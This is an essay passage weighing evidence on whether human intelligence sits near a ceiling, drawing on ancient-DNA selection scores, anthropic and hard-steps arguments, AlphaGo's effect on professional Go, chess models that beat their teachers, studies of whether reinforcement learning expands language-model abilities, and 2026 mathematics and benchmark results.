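A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence. If the score accounts for a plausible 5 per cent of the variation in test results today, its correlation with those results is √0.05 ≈ 0.22. The measured variants would then predict a rise of 0.74 × √0.05 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. Variants that the score misses may have changed too, so the true rise could be larger or smaller.

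It is also unclear what selection was acting on. Intelligence tests did not exist in the Bronze Age, and Akbari and colleagues warn that the variants may have had different effects then. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favored a different metabolism instead. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume. In Iceland, the score for schooling has fallen over the past century.

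Despite these problems, the study is good evidence against Miles's claim that selection on the brain ended when culture began. It also makes it less convincing to explain the human level of intelligence by a shortage of time for evolution to raise it further. In standard deviations per year, the score for intelligence tests rose roughly 30 times as fast as brain size did during its 3 million years of growth. The two quantities are very different, and the growth in brain size probably needed new mutations, while the recent change used existing ones. But if selection can act that quickly, our ancestors' brains were probably close to the best size for their circumstances most of the time, and grew as those circumstances changed.

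The results fit that picture. Akbari and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that, when the best value of a trait shifts, a population moves most of the way to the new value in about 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years, so one would expect a rise that lasts a few thousand years and then fades. Selection could also have faded because clever people stopped having more surviving children than others. Either way, the study gives moderate support to a short rise that then stopped, and almost none to a rise that is still going on.

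The scores also count against one kind of trade-off. Arold mentions an old suggestion that humans are prone to schizophrenia because they have language. The score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, while the score for intelligence tests rose by the same amount. If variants that improve thinking usually raised the risk of schizophrenia, the two scores should have risen together. This doesn't rule out an earlier trade-off in mutations that everyone now shares.

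### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All of this evidence comes from the one planet where we know that something like human intelligence evolved. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain that anyone who can reason about the evolution of intelligence must live on a planet where it happened, however rare that is. This weakens arguments like Chalmers's, which takes evolution's blind success as a sign that people can build a human-level mind too.

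Two universes could each have a billion planets like Earth, with intelligence evolving on half of the planets in one universe and on a single planet in the other. Observers in both would look back and find an unbroken series of improvements leading to themselves, so finding one doesn't tell them which universe they are in. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

Some philosophers disagree. They think our existence is evidence for a universe with more observers, and so for one where intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom discuss both ways of reasoning, and nobody has settled which is correct.

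Yudkowsky's argument is open to the same objection. Only a lineage whose brains grew large enough could study the returns to brain size, so we would see steady growth in our own past even if the growth from ape to human depended on an unlikely run of changes in climate, diet and social life. The objection applies less to the plateau, because observers could have appeared whether or not brains kept growing after reaching the level needed for civilisation.

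Clever animals outside our lineage are also better evidence. People would exist whether or not octopuses and crows could solve puzzles, so we weren't guaranteed to find these abilities in them. Shulman and Bostrom think such cases give real support to the idea that evolution can produce fairly complex minds without extraordinary luck. But crows and people share an ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago and already had a brain, so their similarity can't show how hard it was to evolve a brain. It also can't show how hard the final steps to human-level intelligence were, since no other species has reached that level.

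### Were there hard steps?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered how long evolution normally takes to produce a species like ours. Humans appeared about 4 billion years after life did, and the Earth may remain habitable for only about another billion. Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if the process normally took almost exactly as long as a planet stays habitable. He found it more likely that it normally takes far longer, and that we are on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

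In the model that grew out of this argument, intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than the life of the planet. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced. With n hard steps in a habitable period of T billion years, the average time left after the last one is

T ÷ (n + 1).

If T is 5 billion years and one billion remain, then n + 1 = 5, which suggests about four hard steps. Candidates include the origin of life and the origin of complex cells, each of which seems to have happened only once. The spacing hardly depends on how hard the steps are. On planets where a step happened in time, it happened on average about halfway through the period, whether it normally takes 100 billion years or a trillion. We could therefore infer from the timing that there were hard steps, but not whether the odds against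 us were a thousand to one or a trillion to one.

Dan Mills and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that the timing of each step depended on conditions on Earth. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and for most of the planet's history the air had too little. Once conditions were right, each step may have followed fairly quickly. On this view, humans appeared neither early nor late, and there is no coincidence for Carter to explain.

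They also question whether the supposed hard steps really happened only once. Complex cells might have evolved several times, with all but one line dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first organisms to take a step may have used up the opportunity, so that later ones couldn't compete. *Limits to Learning* similarly suggests that humans may be the only species with a civilisation just because they were first.

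Mills and colleagues offer a plausible alternative but haven't shown that it is true. Testing it would take evidence that the steps happened more than once, or signs of life on other planets. If they are right, human-level intelligence may be fairly common on planets like ours, and our ancestors are less likely to have reached it by a very improbable route. But oxygen in the air would explain only when animals with large brains could appear, not how much better than ours a brain could be.

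## What machines that outperform people show

No other animal thinks better than humans do overall, but engineers have built machines that beat the best people at particular tasks. These machines let us test two claims. The first is that the best human performance is close to the best possible. The second is that a system built from human data can match the people it learned from but not go far beyond them.

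### Go before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero began by placing stones at random and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search explored where they led. As it played, training adjusted the network to predict moves and winners more accurately, and each round made the program only slightly stronger. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than Master, a later version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

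On DeepMind's rating scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol scored about 3,700, and AlphaGo Zero eventually scored more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player can expect to win about one game in 1,800. The best human play was therefore far below the best possible play.

Go also counts against the second claim. Master first learned from human games, and it still became much stronger than any human player. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, but it also had a simpler design, so we can't tell how much learning from human games had limited the earlier versions.

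In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one that KataGo, another superhuman program, chose in the same position, and measured how many percentage points of winning chance the human move gave up. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

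Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of each game, of which a player makes 30. If the gains simply added up, a player who had improved this much would win about 68 per cent of games against an otherwise equal opponent who hadn't.

Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from all recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar move, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was 0.09 points worse.

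That is what we would expect if professional Go had been at a local peak. A player who tried something new usually did worse, so had good reason to return to tradition. Much better ways of playing existed, but few people could have found them by changing one move at a time. AlphaGo gave players examples of this better play, which they could then use as a starting point.

Memorising the machine's moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though about 99 per cent of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" caused the improvement, because they had no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. But no other explanation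 fits the timing nearly as well.

Go is the clearest known case of people stuck at a local peak, because the record is long, the change can be dated, and people turned out to be capable of better play. The limit lay in the tradition of play rather than in the human brain, since professionals had the same brains in 2018 as in 2015. Thousands of able people can therefore compete for decades and still miss methods they are capable of using.

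Better thinking is also different from faster thinking. AlphaGo Zero needed speed to play millions of games in a few weeks. But it learned a better way to play, since people who picked up some of it improved without thinking any faster. The superiority of such programs is limited to Go, and they have weaknesses even there. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games using an odd encircling strategy that another program had discovered.

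### Pupils that beat their teachers

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve without any human examples. A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of a text, mostly from texts that people wrote, so one might expect it to be no better than the people it imitates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games from lichess.org, without telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500. A player at that level should score about 95 per cent against someone rated 1,000. The third model did no better than the best players it learned from.

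The models improved on their teachers by a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move and 10 per cent choose each of six bad ones. A model that imitates the players exactly will find the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move will find it every time. As we would expect from this explanation, the improvement appeared only when Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose the move they rated most probable almost every time.

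A vote can't correct a mistake that most players share. If 60 per cent fall into the same trap, the model that picks the most common move will always fall into it too. Zhang and colleagues found that the method needs players who make different mistakes, and attribute the third model's failure to a lack of this variety.

They also prove that a model can beat all its teachers when each is good at something different. If one player knows openings, another knows endings, and both guess at random elsewhere, the most common move between them is right in both parts. This matters for language models, which learn from specialists in thousands of subjects. Such a model could know more than any one person without having any ideas that were new to everyone.

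So a system can outperform its teachers without departing from the human approach to a task. In this experiment, the advantage came from the number of teachers rather than from a better way of thinking about chess, and 1,500 is an ordinary amateur's rating.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning. A model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some researchers hoped this would take language models beyond what they could learn from human data, as self-play did for Go programs. Others think it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

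To tell these apart, researchers compare the trained model with the "base" model it started from, and give both many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of solving it at least once in k attempts. With p at only 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 92 per cent.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

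Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the base version of a large model solved about nine percentage points more than the trained version within 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level mathematics, they found sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the results.

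By contrast, a model that learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning don't teach new ways to reason, and suggested longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment as remedies.

Nvidia tried longer training in its 2025 method, ProRL. Its developers argued that base models match the trained ones only in subjects where they already perform well, and that reinforcement learning can improve performance a lot in other subjects. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The newer model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

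In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on a model they trained themselves. The table gives some of both groups' results as percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Source | One attempt: base | One attempt: trained | Many attempts: base | Many attempts: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, school competition problems | Chen and colleagues | 64.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 (of 256) | 93.0 |
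| AIME 2025, harder competition problems | Chen and colleagues | 7.4 | 10.8 | 53.3 (of 256) | 46.7 |
| Colouring a graph | Wu and colleagues | 12 | 96 | 100 (of 2,048) | 100 |
| Counting animals' legs | Wu and colleagues | 4 | 28 | 40 (of 1,024) | 30 |

The pattern also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score with one attempt by 2.1 points, but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

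Chen and colleagues don't think such losses show that training teaches nothing new. Training typically gives a model eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would probably be almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't improve its 256-attempt score. More practice can still make the model repeat its most common solutions and lose rarer ones that other problems need. Chen and colleagues found that a fair number of the problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

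They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the score on 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised this score from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of three of the test's 30 problems. On two larger tests the method roughly matched the base model.

The evidence also depends on what "never solved" means. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. And as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in that sense training can never add an answer. But if a model would produce a proof only once in 10³⁰ attempts, nobody will ever see it, just as physics can permit a design that nobody can find. Training that raised the rate to one in ten would, in practice, have added an ability.

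### Choosing between methods and inventing them

In an experiment for *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had learned. They invented arithmetic puzzles in which symbols stand for numbers. Some puzzles give a starting number and a list of steps and ask for the result, so working forwards suits them. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, so they suit working backwards.

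A model first trained only on forward solutions levelled off at about 60 per cent during reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, and one first trained only on backward solutions levelled off at about 50 per cent. A model first trained on both reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which method to use for each puzzle. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at carrying out methods from their earlier training, but it produced no new methods.

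*OMEGA* (2025) provides similar evidence. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on one type of geometry problem from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points, but scores stayed near zero in most cases that required a new kind of solution.

Some results point the other way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve games with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of steps that were new to them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the order of training matters. When a model had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning also increased the number of problems it solved when given 32 attempts.

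Tools may matter too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) let a model search for information on questions where the second search depended on what the first one found. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 out of 100 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that favourable would still happen about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence from a comparison with a model trained to copy expert searches on the same training questions. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the copying model missed, and missed only one that the copying model solved.

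*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, but suggests that training may add new behaviour near the edge of what a model can already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives this some theoretical support, citing a result that reinforcement learning often works only if the base model already produces good answers frequently enough.

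Most of the evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning, as researchers have usually applied it to language models, improves the approaches a model already has and rarely finds new ones. But these experiments used fairly small models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and trained them briefly compared with what the largest companies can afford.

They also don't show a limit on reinforcement learning in general. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so it had no human skill to make more reliable. It always had a success to learn from, because one side wins every game. A language model that solves a problem once in a million tries, by contrast, would need about 125,000 rounds of eight attempts before it could expect a single success.

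### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that machines will need more than human data. Good human data is running out in subjects such as mathematics and programming, they say, and it can't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. They want machines to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results.

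Their best argument comes from history. A machine that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained the weather by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have reasoned about motion as Newton did. Physicists moved beyond these views by making predictions and testing them. A machine that only imitates us, or that people reward only for answers they already find convincing, has no way to discover that we are all wrong about something.

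Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can easily check success. Outside such subjects, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, with people choosing which ones count. But a tutor that improves exam results may only have taught its pupils to pass exams, and a machine that learns from drug trials has to wait for their results. The case for learning from experience is a strong argument that human data sets no permanent limit, but a weaker one that machines will soon surpass us in subjects where feedback is slow or hard to score.

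### Results from 2026

The systems of 2026 combined imitation, reinforcement learning and far more computing power than most academic experiments use. Their most impressive results are in mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system in July 2025 solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller version.

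Few mathematicians, if any, could solve problems from so many specialities, so this looks like superiority across a large part of one field, which is solving problems with definite answers that somebody already knows. A machine could do well at this by combining the knowledge of many specialists, much as the chess models did, and the score doesn't measure how far it also used original ideas.

New theorems are a better test of that. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the author's claim and decide whether the result matters. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes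 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

If most of the manuscripts are correct, they show that a machine trained largely on human work can produce mathematics that people hadn't found. The number of manuscripts is mainly evidence of speed, because experts have spent little time on many open questions. Solutions to problems that good mathematicians had worked on for decades would be much stronger evidence of better thinking. The collection includes a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so specialists' verdicts on results like that will matter more than the total number.

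ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general ability. The player has to work out the rules of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software around it. Neither score is evidence that Astra surpasses people, because people can complete the whole test and no model can score higher than that.

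*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is less clearly defined than mathematics and involves understanding people, but it is still a single task. It is unclear how much of the AI's advantage comes from better judgement about what will move someone, and how much from producing relevant facts faster than a person can.

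Machines did worse when they had to carry out research from beginning to end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A second model performed similarly on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and companies had released stronger models by September. Still, the failure fits the other results, because the agents could do work that a computer can check but fell short when researchers judged the work as a whole.

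None of these results covers enough tasks to show superhuman intelligence in general.

### Why a victory doesn't measure the next peak

People who expect machines to far surpass us often point out that progress rarely stops at the human level. AlphaGo's ratings support this, rising from about 3,100 to more than 5,000 without levelling off near the best professionals. But Go provides a score that a program can use to improve at any level of play. The chess model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 had no such score, and it stopped at about their level.

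No existing result shows how far machines can surpass human performance. When a machine beats people, that shows only that better performance than theirs is possible. Like chess, Go has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows how close AlphaGo Zero came to it. A player could beat an opponent 100 games to 0 and be almost perfect or still far from it. Tests with a maximum score don't settle the question either, because they can't distinguish a machine that gets nearly everything right from one that is far more capable.
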